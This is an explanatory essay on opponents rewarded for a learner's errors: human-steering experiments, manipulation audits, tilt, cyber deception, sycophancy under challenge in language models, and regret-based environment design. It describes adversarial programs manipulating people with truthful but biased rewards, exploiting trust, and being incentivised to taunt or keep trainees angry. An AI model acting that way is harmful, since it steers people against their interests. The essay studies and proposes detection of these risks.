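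The search can also lead to bad chess. In one of Joshi's self-play test games, a quiet rook move would have kept the position level. The program instead pushed a pawn and reached a position that looked about even at a glance but was badly losing for the side that had just moved. Rewarding a sparring program for a trainee's errors does not discourage such gambles if they work often enough, and the trainee might learn to look for tricks that no sound opponent would try.

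The learner's own impression is a poor guide to what kind of opponent it faced. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that playing the bot "feels like playing chess while tired" and that the blunders keep coming, though the bot had done nothing to cause tiredness. A run of well-chosen traps may feel to the learner much like being worn down.

Time pressure is the closest thing the odds bots have to a taunt. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, estimates that the knight-odds bot performed at about 2630 on the international rating scale in games with at least five minutes per player. With one minute each plus a second per move, it won 178 games, drew 2 and lost none, against opponents with an average Lichess rating of 2560. The developers had expected this, because extra time helps the weaker player more. People choose the time limit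 when they challenge these bots, but an opponent that could set the limit and was rewarded for the learner's errors would learn to make it as short as the designer allowed.

### Steering people with honest feedback

The Leela team tunes its bots against imitations of human players. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, turned the same idea into a general method and tested it on people in three laboratory tasks. Their experiment is the clearest on what happens when a program learns to push human choices in a direction someone else has picked.

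The method has three steps.

1. People do the task without any interference. The researchers then train a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of past trials from one trial to the next, to predict each person's next choice. They call this network the learner model.
2. The researchers freeze the learner model and train a second program, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary earns reward when the model does what the researchers have chosen as the goal. Training directly on people would be too slow, because the adversary needs hundreds of thousands of practice steps.
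3. The finished adversary meets new people. In two of the three tasks, the learner model watches each person's choices and updates its summary, and the adversary uses this summary to decide what to do next.

In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward, worth one cent. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one square, the target. Before each choice, it decided whether each square would pay, and the screen then showed the true result. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it couldn't favor the target by giving it more rewards.

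The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time on average. With equal rewards on both sides, a person with no preference would have chosen it 50 percent of the time.

To see how the adversary managed this, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the learner model and examined the sequence of rewards. The adversary usually began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the model had settled on the target, the adversary put rewards on the other square, where they counted towards the 25 but the model didn't see them. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which kept the model choosing it and saved rewards for later. If the model strayed, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while.

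One simulated learner tended to try the other square, find nothing, and return to the target on the next trial. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after each of these visits, so the learner kept missing the reward.

The adversary's success depended heavily on its model of the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple rule that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. This adversary got Q-learning programs to choose the target 73 percent of the time, but the model of human choice only 58 percent of the time. The adversary trained for people did similarly badly against Q-learning, at 55 percent. A training opponent also needs a good model of the learner to find real weaknesses, so a designer who keeps the model crude to prevent manipulation also makes the opponent less useful for training.

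The second task comes closest to rewarding an opponent for errors, because the adversary's goal was to cause as many mistakes as possible. In each of 350 trials, people saw a signal either to press the space bar or to hold back. Nine in ten signals meant "press". The adversary could change only the order of the signals, and it had no information about how a particular person was doing.

The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the signals in random order. The adversary spread the "hold back" signals across the session but put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. Putting them all in the last few minutes would probably have backfired, since people would only have needed to stay alert for a short time.

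This adversary left the number of trials and the share of each signal in the expected-error formula unchanged. It still raised the total because the error rate for a given signal depends on when that signal appears. If random order counts as the neutral opponent, the adversary induced about 2.2 of the 11.7 errors, or a little under a fifth.

Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that this effect is small, though they consider any significant change an achievement in such a bare task. They also excluded everyone in both groups who made 32 or more errors, so the averages would not include anyone the adversary's order disrupted that badly.

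The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could hand any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount handed over, and the adversary could return none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

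The first adversary built trust and then exploited it. It repaid generously in the early rounds, and when a partner invested very little, it sometimes returned as much as three quarters of the tripled sum to encourage them. Its repayments then fell sharply, reaching nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 human partners than a trustee that repaid at random.

The fair version, which played 155 people, also returned a lot at first to encourage investment. Later it returned amounts in proportion to what people invested. For example, if someone invested 10 of their 20 units, it returned about 30 percent of the tripled sum, leaving each side with roughly 20. It ended with a smaller gap in earnings than either the greedy or the random adversary. The fair and greedy adversaries used the same method and similar opening tactics, but later behaved differently because the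 researchers gave them different rewards.

These results suggest that forbidding an opponent to lie may not be enough to keep it honest. In the first task, every piece of feedback was true and the totals were equal, yet people still came away with a false impression of which square was more rewarding. A chess tutor could do something similar without lying, by showing a pupil only the games in which an unsound opening won.

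The experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues support the claim that a program can move people's choices in short, simple games without breaking the rules. This is narrower than the "potentially quite staggering" implications Dezfouli described in a 2021 news release from the Australian research agency CSIRO. The researchers built their adversaries to steer people, so the experiments don't show that an opponent rewarded for finding weaknesses will start to steer by itself. Nobody tested the participants afterwards without the adversary, so they may have become better at spotting a biased schedule of rewards, or they may have kept a bad habit.

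### Choice engineering and the cost to the person steered

The two-square task came from a competition. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) asked whether mathematical models of choice could influence people more effectively than general psychological principles. Using such principles is known as choice architecture, and one example is registering people as organ donors unless they opt out. They called the mathematical alternative *choice engineering* and invited researchers to submit schedules or programs that would push people towards one of two options. Dezfouli and colleagues borrowed the competition's rules, which set 100 choices in total and 25 rewards for each option.

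The competition eventually involved 3,521 people. The program that pushed them furthest toward the target was RaCaS, short for "regularity as carrot and stick", which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They built it on the hunch that people like regularity, without a mathematical model of choice. Its participants chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, almost the same rate as with Dezfouli and colleagues' trained adversary.

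RaCaS rewarded choices of the target in a pattern that was easy to follow. At first every second choice of the target earned a reward, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, before the gaps shortened again. The pattern paused when a person tried the other option and resumed when they returned to the target. Most rewards for the other option were available when the target was also due to give one, so a person following the pattern would miss them. The program placed the rest in the last few trials, when many people had stopped checking the other option.

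The less often people tried the other side, the more easily the program could hide rewards there, and the worse that side looked when they did try it, so they tried it even less. Judging by the study's averages, people found roughly 19 rewards in about 70 choices of the target, and 6 or 7 in about 30 choices of the other side. The target therefore seemed to give rewards more often, although the program had put the same number on each side.

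The steering also cost people money. Participants under RaCaS won no more than they could have expected by choosing at random. Those who chose the target between 40 and 60 percent of the time found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6. Participants were trying to earn as much as they could, and each reward was worth a cent, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues can't say exactly what attracted people to the pattern. It may have been predictability itself, a sense of control, or a dislike of uncertainty.

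Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), who organised the competition, reached a different conclusion. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, they found that choice engineering was the most successful method in their task. The winning model, CATIE, beat both Q-learning and strategies based on psychological intuition, according to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*. The two papers probably differ because they refer to different halves of the competition. In one half, entrants had to fix the whole schedule of rewards in advance, and an earlier paper by the organisers covered only that half. RaCaS competed in the other half, where programs could react to each choice.

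For a designer, it matters more that both approaches worked than that they disagree. Musaffar et al. (2026), in *Learning to Lie*, found something similar when they attacked small teams of people and AI systems, where a model based on cognitive psychology did not do much worse. An opponent therefore doesn't need a sophisticated model of the learner to steer it, and could find a pattern like RaCaS's by trial and error.

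Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*, a news release about the organisers' paper, lists education among the possible uses of choice engineering. For example, a tutor might use patterns of rewards to keep a pupil practising fractions. But the competition measured only which button people pressed. A tutoring program trained on the same measure would learn to keep pupils choosing fractions, whether or not they improved.

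### Looking for steering in the record

An inspector who checks each message and total separately will find nothing wrong if they are all accurate. In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, George, Iyer and colleagues propose looking for changes in the person's behaviour instead.

They study adversaries like those of Dezfouli and colleagues on the two-square task and the press-or-hold-back task. They replace the larger networks used to model people's choices with trained networks that have only four internal units, which are small enough to map completely. The map shows where the network would settle if the same event kept happening. Such a resting point is called an *attractor* if the network returns to it after a small disturbance.

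The resting point for a person who keeps choosing an option and getting nothing is normally −0.24, but it moves to +1.11 under the adversary. If these numbers are log-odds, the usual scale for such networks, the chance of choosing the option would rise from about 44 percent to about 75 percent, and the person would go from slightly avoiding an unrewarded option to sticking with it.

George and colleagues propose an audit in which an inspector trains one of the small networks on a log of a user's choices and rewards, then finds this resting point. If the point lies outside the range found in people nobody is steering, the inspector flags the user's reward schedule as possibly manipulative. The inspector doesn't need access to the program that set the schedule.

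The resting points are properties of networks trained to imitate people, so they describe people only indirectly. A large shift in a resting point also need not mean a large change in behaviour. In the press-or-hold-back task, the resting point for "hold back" signals changes sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, yet Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary caused only about two extra errors per person in their version of the task. People see a mix of signals, so they may never get near a resting point that would take a long run of identical signals to reach.

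The audit could penalise an excellent coach if the inspector compared trainees with untrained players, just as scoring a tutor by changes in belief could penalise an excellent tutor. The inspector would need to compare the trainees with people who had trained with an opponent known to be fair. For a new kind of sparring program, that group wouldn't exist until the designer paid for one.

George and colleagues also report that the map can identify vulnerable people in advance. The position of the resting point before any steering correlates at −0.60 with how far the adversary later moves the person, which accounts for about a third of the variation between people. The 36 percent who resisted were close to indifferent between the options at the start. A designer could use this measurement to protect the people most at risk, but an opponent that earns points for errors could use it to choose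 which trainees to target first.

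## Frustration and demoralisation as ways to raise errors

In the invented chess example, taunts make the trainee 25 percentage points more likely to err in every position. Poker players call this *tilt*, a loss of composure after which a player's decisions get worse. *Playing for keeps or just playing with emotion?*, a study of video-game players, traces the word to pinball, where a frustrated player would shake the machine until it displayed "tilt" and ended the game.

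Torrance, Roderique-Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualising emotional and cognitive dysregulation amongst sports bettors*, describe tilting as a rise in irrational, impulsive and strategically weak bets after things go badly. A chess player could make similar mistakes. An angry trainee may move at once instead of checking for forks. One who has just lost a rook may launch a reckless attack to win it back, much as gamblers chase their losses. Others keep thinking about the last blunder and miss a threat on the far side of the board, or stop trying.

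According to *Sleep or Play Online Poker?*, tilt can follow a bad hand, losing a large bet despite good odds, or intimidation by other players, and tiredness contributes to it. An opponent can cause most of these. A sparring program without a chat window can't insult the trainee, but it could still repeatedly let the trainee build a winning position and then use a trap to win.

Much of the evidence on tilt comes from players' own accounts. Torrance and colleagues' online questionnaire of 225 sports bettors measured how often they thought they tilted, but not how much worse their decisions became. *Playing for keeps or just playing with emotion?* notes a lack of empirical research on tilt in video games and mixed evidence on whether experienced players suffer less from it.

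A coach shouldn't always avoid tilt. *Tilt in Online Poker* calls it an integral part of learning the game, because good players have to recognise and manage it. More experienced players say their only defence is to end the session. A coach might therefore provoke a willing player and then practise stopping with them, but a program that earns a point per error gets no more points once the player stops.

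### When discouragement lasts

Tilt passes, often after a break, but discouragement can outlast the opponent that caused it. The classic experiments on this used dogs. *From helplessness to controllability* recounts how Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, at the University of Pennsylvania, gave dogs 64 trials in which a tone accompanied a shock to the feet. They later put the dogs in a box where jumping a low hurdle would end a shock. Other dogs learned this very easily, but most of the previously shocked dogs never did.

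Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, then graduate students in the same laboratory, proposed that the dogs failed because they had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, and had carried this expectation into the new box. This is called *learned helplessness*. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* describes later experiments in which people showed similar deficits after loud tones they couldn't control or problems they couldn't solve. People seem to become helpless because their actions make no difference, not just because the experience is unpleasant.

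Maier and Seligman later reversed their central claim. In the revised account, passivity is the default reaction to prolonged bad events, and an animal has to learn that it has some control. Brain research gives this some support. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* reports that uncontrollable stress strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small part of the brainstem, and that suppressing this region can prevent the lasting effects.

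Unsolvable problems are harmful on both accounts of learned helplessness. On the original account, they teach a pupil that effort is pointless. On the revised account, they deprive the pupil of successes that would have curbed passivity, which suggests that a tutor does the most damage by setting impossible problems at the start. But a chess lesson is very different from inescapable shocks, and failing a few hard puzzles doesn't make a pupil helpless.

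A pupil who made an error out of anger should usually pass a retest with a neutral opponent, but a discouraged pupil may fail the retest too. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* explains that people who have come to see their efforts as useless may go on believing this even when effort would work.

### Forty people against a talking robot

Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, tested whether disparaging remarks from a machine make people play worse. At Carnegie Mellon University, 40 people each played 35 rounds of a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. Regardless of how well they played, Pepper encouraged half of them, for example by calling them great players, and disparaged the other half, for example by calling them terrible players.

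In each round, the player chose one of eight gates to attack. The screen showed the reward R for an unguarded gate, the penalty Y for a guarded one, and the chance g that a guard was there. The expected value of a gate was

U = R(1 − g) − gY

For example, a gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a 25 percent chance of a guard was worth 8 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 5 points on average.

Players don't always choose the best gate, so Roth and colleagues fitted a model in which better gates are merely more likely choices:

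chance of choosing gate c = exp(λU_c) ÷ the sum of exp(λU) over all eight gates

If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and the higher λ is, the more reliably the player picks the best gate. The encouraged group had a λ of 0.58 and the disparaged group had a λ of 0.51. So if one gate is worth a point more than another, an encouraged player is 1.79 times as likely to choose it as the other, and a disparaged player is 1.66 times as likely.

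That difference is small, and Roth and colleagues give no significance test for it. It also didn't show up in the game results, where 16 of the 20 players in the disparaged group beat the robot, compared with 15 of 20 in the encouraged group.

Some of the participants played a second session in which the robot switched its manner. Those who heard disparagement first had a λ of 0.39, which rose to 0.49 when the robot became encouraging. λ also rose, from 0.23 to 0.30, for those who heard encouragement first and disparagement second. Both groups improved with practice, and the group that heard disparagement first played more rationally in both sessions. Differences between the people may therefore have mattered more than anything the robot said, and could also explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.51.

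The study had no silent robot for comparison, so disparagement may have hurt players, encouragement may have helped them, or talk of any kind may have hindered them. Twelve of the 40 participants thought the robot was trying to distract them, including four who had heard only encouragement. Participants received a fixed payment and saw the results of their choices only after the last round, so the game excluded loss-chasing, one of the main ways tilt does damage.

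The effect on mood was clearer. Encouraged players felt happier afterwards and liked the activity more, both to a statistically significant degree. This suggests that taunting reduces a trainee's enjoyment more reliably than it causes errors. Roth and colleagues also mention earlier work suggesting that a threatening robot may improve people's control of their attention.

### Wearing down attackers on purpose

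In computer security, defenders openly want their human opponents to do badly. In 2023, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began ReSCIND, a 45-month programme that aims to make network intruders less effective by exploiting their psychological limits. IARPA's *ReSCIND* (2024), a programme sheet, describes manipulating an attacker's judgement and reaction, "potentially causing long-term effects". The programme has since produced more than 20 studies of human subjects, according to its web page, IARPA's *ReSCIND*.

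IARPA says its goal is to waste attackers' time and effort, and doesn't name frustration as an aim. *ASCEND*, from its contractor SRI, a research institute, comes closer by describing how to change an attacker's behaviour by amplifying the "cognitive-emotional state" that encourages biased decisions.

The programme manager, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, had earlier studied decoys, which are fake machines that look real when an attacker scans the network. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a trial with three professional red teamers, who attack networks to test them. Decoys made up 19 percent of the machines but attracted 83 percent of the attacks. When these attacks failed, the team blamed their typing or their tools rather than the machines.

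In a much larger later experiment, *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues (2019) recruited 132 red teamers and varied whether the network contained decoys and whether the instructions warned of possible deception. At the end of each day, participants rated their confusion, self-doubt, confidence, surprise and frustration. In both warned groups, participants who were more frustrated also reported more self-doubt. But frustration correlated with confusion even among participants who faced no decoys and got no warning, so the task itself was probably frustrating.

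In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed how well 123 of the participants did on the first day. The table gives the average number of successful attacks that people in each group reported.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Decoys | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The decoys made a statistically significant difference. The warning alone had no significant effect, although some people who received it blamed deception that didn't exist. One complained of spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere".

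Frustration may not have caused any of this. The decoys added 50 targets on which no attack could succeed, so even a calm attacker would have lost time to them. The group with both decoys and a warning made the least progress, but its members may not have been especially demoralised. Only 24 percent of them wrote mainly about failure in their end-of-day reports, compared with 27 percent of those who faced neither. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the warning gave people an excuse for failing.

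Shade, Rogers and colleagues likewise found in *The Moonraker Study* that deception stopped people from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised. Confusion is easier to cause than despair because a defender can create it with false information.

In a ReSCIND study, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 61 people spend two days attacking a simulated business network. For some of them, the network contained psychological traps, such as a note offering stolen login details as a quick but risky way forward. In the second round of the experiment, attackers who faced the traps aimed 49.5 percent of their commands at machines on the real route to the data, compared with 67.8 percent for those who didn't. Those who faced the traps also made less progress, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495) and the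 groups took part months apart.

One trap, which seemed designed to annoy, disguised a command so that using it closed the attacker's own session. Beltz and colleagues looked for an increase in attempts to log back in but found no clear one. They had originally planned to overwhelm attackers' rational thinking with emotion and stress, and they say this approach needs more research. Their results, like those from Tularosa, are better evidence that a designer can misdirect skilled people than that upsetting them can make them err.

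### When taunting pays

If taunts work as well as they do in the chess example, the program gets 5.6 errors per session from steering alone and 10.6 from steering with taunts. But people who dislike a session may not come back. Assume, again with invented numbers, that the trainee returns after 95 percent of sessions without taunts and 85 percent of sessions with them.

If the program gets e errors per session and the trainee returns with probability r each time, the expected total over T sessions is

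e × (1 + r + r² + … + rᵀ⁻¹) = e × (1 − rᵀ) ÷ (1 − r)

| Sessions available | Errors from steering alone | Errors from steering with taunts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 57 |
| 17 | 65 | 66 |
| 18 | 68 | 67 |
| No limit | 112 | 71 |

Taunting produces more total errors than honesty in courses of up to 17 sessions, but fewer in longer ones. Taunts nearly double the errors in each session but triple the chance that the trainee leaves after it. With no limit on the number of sessions, the expected total is e ÷ (1 − r), where e is the number of errors per session and r is the chance that the trainee returns for another.

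The program can change its approach during the course. A session of taunts adds 5 errors now and lowers the chance that the trainee returns by 10 percentage points. If a returning trainee would go on to make F more errors, the taunts lose 0.10 × F expected errors, so they raise the total whenever F is below 50. In the final session F is zero, so taunting loses no later errors. In a ten-session course, the program causes the most errors by waiting two sessions and taunting in the last eight. The greedy adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game behaved similarly, repaying its partners generously at first and nothing in the last round.

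The risk of losing the learner therefore deters taunting only over long horizons, and not always then. If the training algorithm weights each session at less than about 94 percent of the one before, taunting is the program's better strategy even when training has no end date. The same is true if taunted trainees return 91 percent of the time instead of 85. And a pupil whose school requires the program can't leave, so the program loses no sessions by taunting. A long horizon also gives the program an incentive to preserve the weaknesses that earn it reward.

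A designer might try to fix this by rewarding the program each time the trainee returns, but the reward would have to be large. With two sessions left, a returning trainee is worth 10.6 errors to the program, so the reward must be worth more than 39.4 errors to bring the total above 50. The reward for a single return would then equal the errors from about seven honest sessions.

With rewards of that size, the program would earn most of its points by bringing the trainee back, by whatever means. It could end each session just after a narrow loss or in the middle of a game. Tilt might also bring trainees back. *Sleep or Play Online Poker?* reports that tilt makes it difficult for gamblers to stop, and *Tilt in Online Poker* predicts that stopping is hardest for impulsive players with symptoms of anxiety or depression. If anger brings some trainees back for revenge, the assumption that taunts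 drive people away is wrong for them, and a program rewarded for both errors and returns would earn more for each by keeping them angry.

### What tilt could mean for an AI learner

An AI learner can show the same pattern of errors as a person on tilt, whether or not it feels anything. A person on tilt makes worse decisions of every kind after an upsetting event unrelated to the task, and recovers after a break. For a language model, the event could be a string of insults and the break a new conversation. A designer could ask the model the same hundred questions in a new conversation and after the insults, then compare the error rates.

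Lasting discouragement would need a change to the learner's parameters. This could happen in a very simple program that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each of two actions, pressing a lever and waiting. Pressing carries a small penalty for the energy it uses and, for now, achieves nothing, so its estimate falls below the estimate for waiting. If the program always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will never press the lever again, and the estimate will stay low even if the lever starts to work. Designers usually make such programs try other options now and then, which would let this one recover. But an opponent that kept setting impossible tasks could still make the program favour waiting for a long time.

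Challenging a model's answers is a related way to produce errors. *Are You Sure?* (2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which a language model answers a question, is challenged, and then confirms or changes its answer. Some challenges were bare questions such as "Are you absolutely certain about that?" In others, the speaker appealed to authority, for example by claiming a doctorate in linguistics or saying that a teacher had called the answer wrong. The challenges reduced the models' accuracy.

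The researchers left out tasks on which a model didn't start at least five percentage points above chance, because a model that is only guessing loses nothing by guessing again. A model that knows more has more to lose. If A is its accuracy before the challenge, f the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, its accuracy afterwards is

A × (1 − f) + (1 − A) × c

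Suppose a hypothetical model gets 80 percent of its answers right at first but, when challenged, abandons 20 percent of its right answers and corrects 40 percent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 0.64 + 0.08 = 72 percent. The model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, but it starts with four times as many right answers. An opponent that earns a point per error could score points by challenging every answer, without knowing anything about the subject.

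This is more like the pupil who trusts a tutor's "are you sure?" than like tilt. The challenge concerns one answer, and the model may have learned from its training text that people mostly ask this when something is wrong. To detect tilt, the designer would have to check whether the model also does worse on the next, unrelated question.

The experiment used models from 2023, and newer ones may be better at sticking to correct answers. But the penalty in *ReCrit*'s reward suggests the problem was still a concern in 2026.

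## Rewarding regret, the gap between actual and best play

An opponent that sets the tasks can make a learner fail by setting tasks nobody can do. Dennis and colleagues saw this happen to an AI learner, a simulated hopping robot. Their opponent pushed on the robot's joints and got more reward the worse the robot did. For the first 300 rounds of training, the researchers capped the opponent's strength at a rising fraction of the robot's own. Once the opponent reached full strength, the robot's score fell to zero and stayed there.

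An opponent rewarded with regret, the best achievable return minus the learner's, gets nothing for setting impossible tasks. If the best possible score in a maze is 10 and the learner scores 7, the opponent's reward is 3. Once practice raises the learner's score to 9, the same maze earns the opponent only 1, so it has to look for another weakness.

Rewarding regret also leads the opponent to favour the easiest task that the learner fails, which is probably where a human teacher would start too. In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues used, the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With 250 steps allowed, a good player gets 0.96 for a maze that takes 10 steps and 0.64 for one that takes 100. If the learner fails both, the opponent gets more reward for the short one.

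### How PAIRED works

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains the builder, the learner and a second agent together. It uses the second agent's return in place of the best achievable return. Each round has four steps.

1. The builder places a starting point, a goal and up to 50 blocks of wall on a grid.
2. The learner and the second agent each attempt the maze several times.
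3. The method estimates regret as the second agent's best return minus the learner's average return.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the builder and the second agent to raise that number, and the learner to lower it.

The builder and the second agent are therefore on the same team.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes designed by people. In a labyrinth, the PAIRED learners reached the goal in 40 percent of trials. Learners whose builder was rewarded when they failed reached it in 10 percent, and learners trained on random mazes never reached it. In a harder maze, the PAIRED learners succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the others never did.

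Impossible mazes can still cause trouble early on. In another version, the builder filled in the grid one square at a time. Learners trained this way could solve only paths of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that this builder, before training, makes mostly impossible mazes. Since these all have zero regret, the builder gets no signal about how to improve.

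### What the guarantee covers

PAIRED comes with a mathematical guarantee, which applies when the three programs reach a *Nash equilibrium*. This is a state in which none of them could do better by changing its own strategy alone. The guarantee also requires that the builder and the second agent couldn't do better by changing their strategies together. Under these conditions, the learner's strategy is one that minimises

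the largest value, over all environments, of (best achievable return − learner's return)

This is called *minimax regret*. It protects the learner against its worst environment, whereas training on random environments improves its average.

An example from Dennis and colleagues shows the difference. There are five environments, and a score of 75 or more counts as success. One strategy scores 75 in all five. Five others each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each strategy. These five average 80, so a designer who looks at averages would prefer one of them. But each has a regret of 100 where it fails. Minimax regret selects the first strategy because its regret is never above 25.

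Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some strategy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the gap between success and failure is larger than the variation within either, then a minimax-regret strategy also succeeds wherever success is possible.

Both results depend on conditions that may not hold. Programs that learn against each other can keep changing without reaching an equilibrium. There may also be no strategy that succeeds in every environment, because the learner can't always tell which one it is in.

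### Regret that practice can't remove

Suppose the opponent can set either the maze above or a choice between two doors. One door has a prize of 10 behind it, and the learner can't tell which. A player who knew where the prize was would get 10. The learner gets 5 on average by choosing at random, so its regret is 5. It can't do better by favouring the left door, because the opponent would then hide the prize on the right more often.

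The maze has a regret of 3, which practice could remove. The doors always have a regret of 5, so the opponent keeps choosing them and the learner never practises the maze. The guarantee doesn't help because the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 5. A learner that scores 5 in the maze therefore satisfies the guarantee as well as one that scores 10.

By the earlier criteria, opening the wrong door is an error that recurs with any neutral opponent but fails on answerability.

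Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this *irreducible regret* and show that it can stop learning. Their experiments replace the trained builder with a selection method that generates random environments, stores those with the highest regret and trains the learner on them. They calculated regret exactly or almost exactly, so estimation errors can't explain the results.

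In one experiment, about half of the randomly generated mazes were T-shaped corridors with a hidden goal at one end. Turning toward the goal earned 1 and turning away from it lost 1. The method soon trained the learner almost entirely on these corridors, and the learner did poorly on ordinary mazes.

In another, the method could choose mazes in which the learner saw nothing, and it again chose almost only those. Beukman and colleagues calculated the best return from the shortest path to the goal, which a learner that sees nothing cannot see, so removing its sight raised regret without revealing any fault in how it navigates. The learner still solved many of the test mazes. If a designer lets an opponent control what the learner sees, and measures regret against a player who sees everything, the opponent is rewarded for hiding information from the learner.

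The most extreme numbers come from a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. When the learner can see which lever is correct, the right choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so regret is never more than 2. When the answer is hidden, the learner earns or loses 10 instead. Guessing then averages 10 × 1/64 − 10 × 63/64, or about −9.7, which gives a regret of about 19.7 that the learner can't reduce. The standard method trained its learner almost exclusively on hidden answers, and the learner later failed even when it could see the correct lever.

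Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement called ReMiDi, an algorithm that trains in rounds. The first round is ordinary regret training. The algorithm then fixes the learner's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the environments chosen so far, and the opponent must choose environments that the learner can tell apart from those. In the example, the learner keeps tossing a coin at the doors, and the second round consists of mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that worst-case regret never rises overall, and that the worst regret among the remaining environments can't rise from one round to the next.

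With the refinement, the learner always pulled the correct lever when it could see which lever was correct. Beukman and colleagues also trained four simulated robots to walk. The opponent could disturb their movements or make them guess an arbitrary action, with a reward of 10,000 for a right guess and a penalty of 10,000 for a wrong one. The table gives the robots' average walking scores after training, with no disturbance.

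| Simulated robot | Standard regret training | Refined method |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

These differences are large because Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to have a lot of irreducible regret. They acknowledge that irreducible regret hasn't been a major problem in most earlier tests, where one strategy could often do well everywhere.

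The refinement leaves some practical problems unsolved. The algorithm has to determine whether a series of observations could have come from an earlier environment. Beukman and colleagues could compute this in their simulations, but doing so would be hard in a messier setting. The proofs also assume that each round reaches equilibrium. If a round ends too soon, the algorithm may preserve mistakes the learner could still have corrected. The learner also still spends the whole first round on doors.

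### A lucky or weak second agent

PAIRED's second agent sees no more of an environment than the learner does, so it might seem that the doors would earn the builder nothing. If both agents toss a coin, both average 5. But PAIRED compares the second agent's *best* attempt with the learner's average. If the second agent makes k attempts and remembers nothing between them, the expected estimate is

10 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ) − 5

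The result is zero with one attempt, 2.5 with two, and about 4.4 with four, so the builder can earn reward from luck. Dennis and colleagues chose this formula because it reduced noise and rewarded difficult but solvable mazes more accurately, and it probably does so in mazes without hidden prizes.

Comparing averages would stop the second agent's luck from counting, but the two teammates could still coordinate. The builder could always hide the prize behind the left door, and the second agent could always open that door. The second agent then gets 10, while a learner that guesses averages 5. Once the learner learns to open the left door too, the team gains by switching to the right. A designer can't simply forbid this, because the minimax-regret guarantee assumes that the builder and the second agent respond to the learner as well as any pair could.

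A weak second agent causes the opposite error. In the maze where the best score is 10 and the learner gets 7, a second agent that gets 6 makes the estimated regret −1, so the builder isn't rewarded for finding a real weakness. Since the second agent trains alongside the learner, the two may also share weaknesses. If neither has learned to turn left, the estimated regret is zero in mazes that require left turns.

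Dennis and colleagues prove a weaker result for builders and second agents that don't coordinate. At equilibrium, the learner does at least as well as the second agent in every environment, because it could always have copied the second agent's strategy. This guarantee is stronger when the second agent is better.

Dennis and colleagues also tried to strengthen the comparison. In one variant, two agents attempted each maze, and whichever did better served as the second agent. In another, a population of agents attempted each maze, and the method compared the best result with the average. Learners from both variants did better on difficult test mazes than learners trained on random mazes or by a builder rewarded for the learner's failures, but worse than learners from ordinary PAIRED. Dennis and colleagues think the loss of coordination may be the reason, and call for tests in other settings.

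### Errors in estimated regret

Many later methods have no second agent. They generate environments at random and estimate regret from the learner's own record. One common estimate is

highest return the learner has ever had in this environment − return it predicts for itself

The prediction comes from a part of the learner that training algorithms use to judge whether an attempt went better or worse than expected.

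Suppose the learner always completes a maze for the full score of 10 but predicts a score of only 6. The true regret is 0, but the estimate is 4. Another solvable maze is also worth 10, but the learner has never completed it and predicts 0. The true regret there is 10, but the estimate is 0. The estimate therefore ranks a maze the learner has mastered above one it can't yet do.

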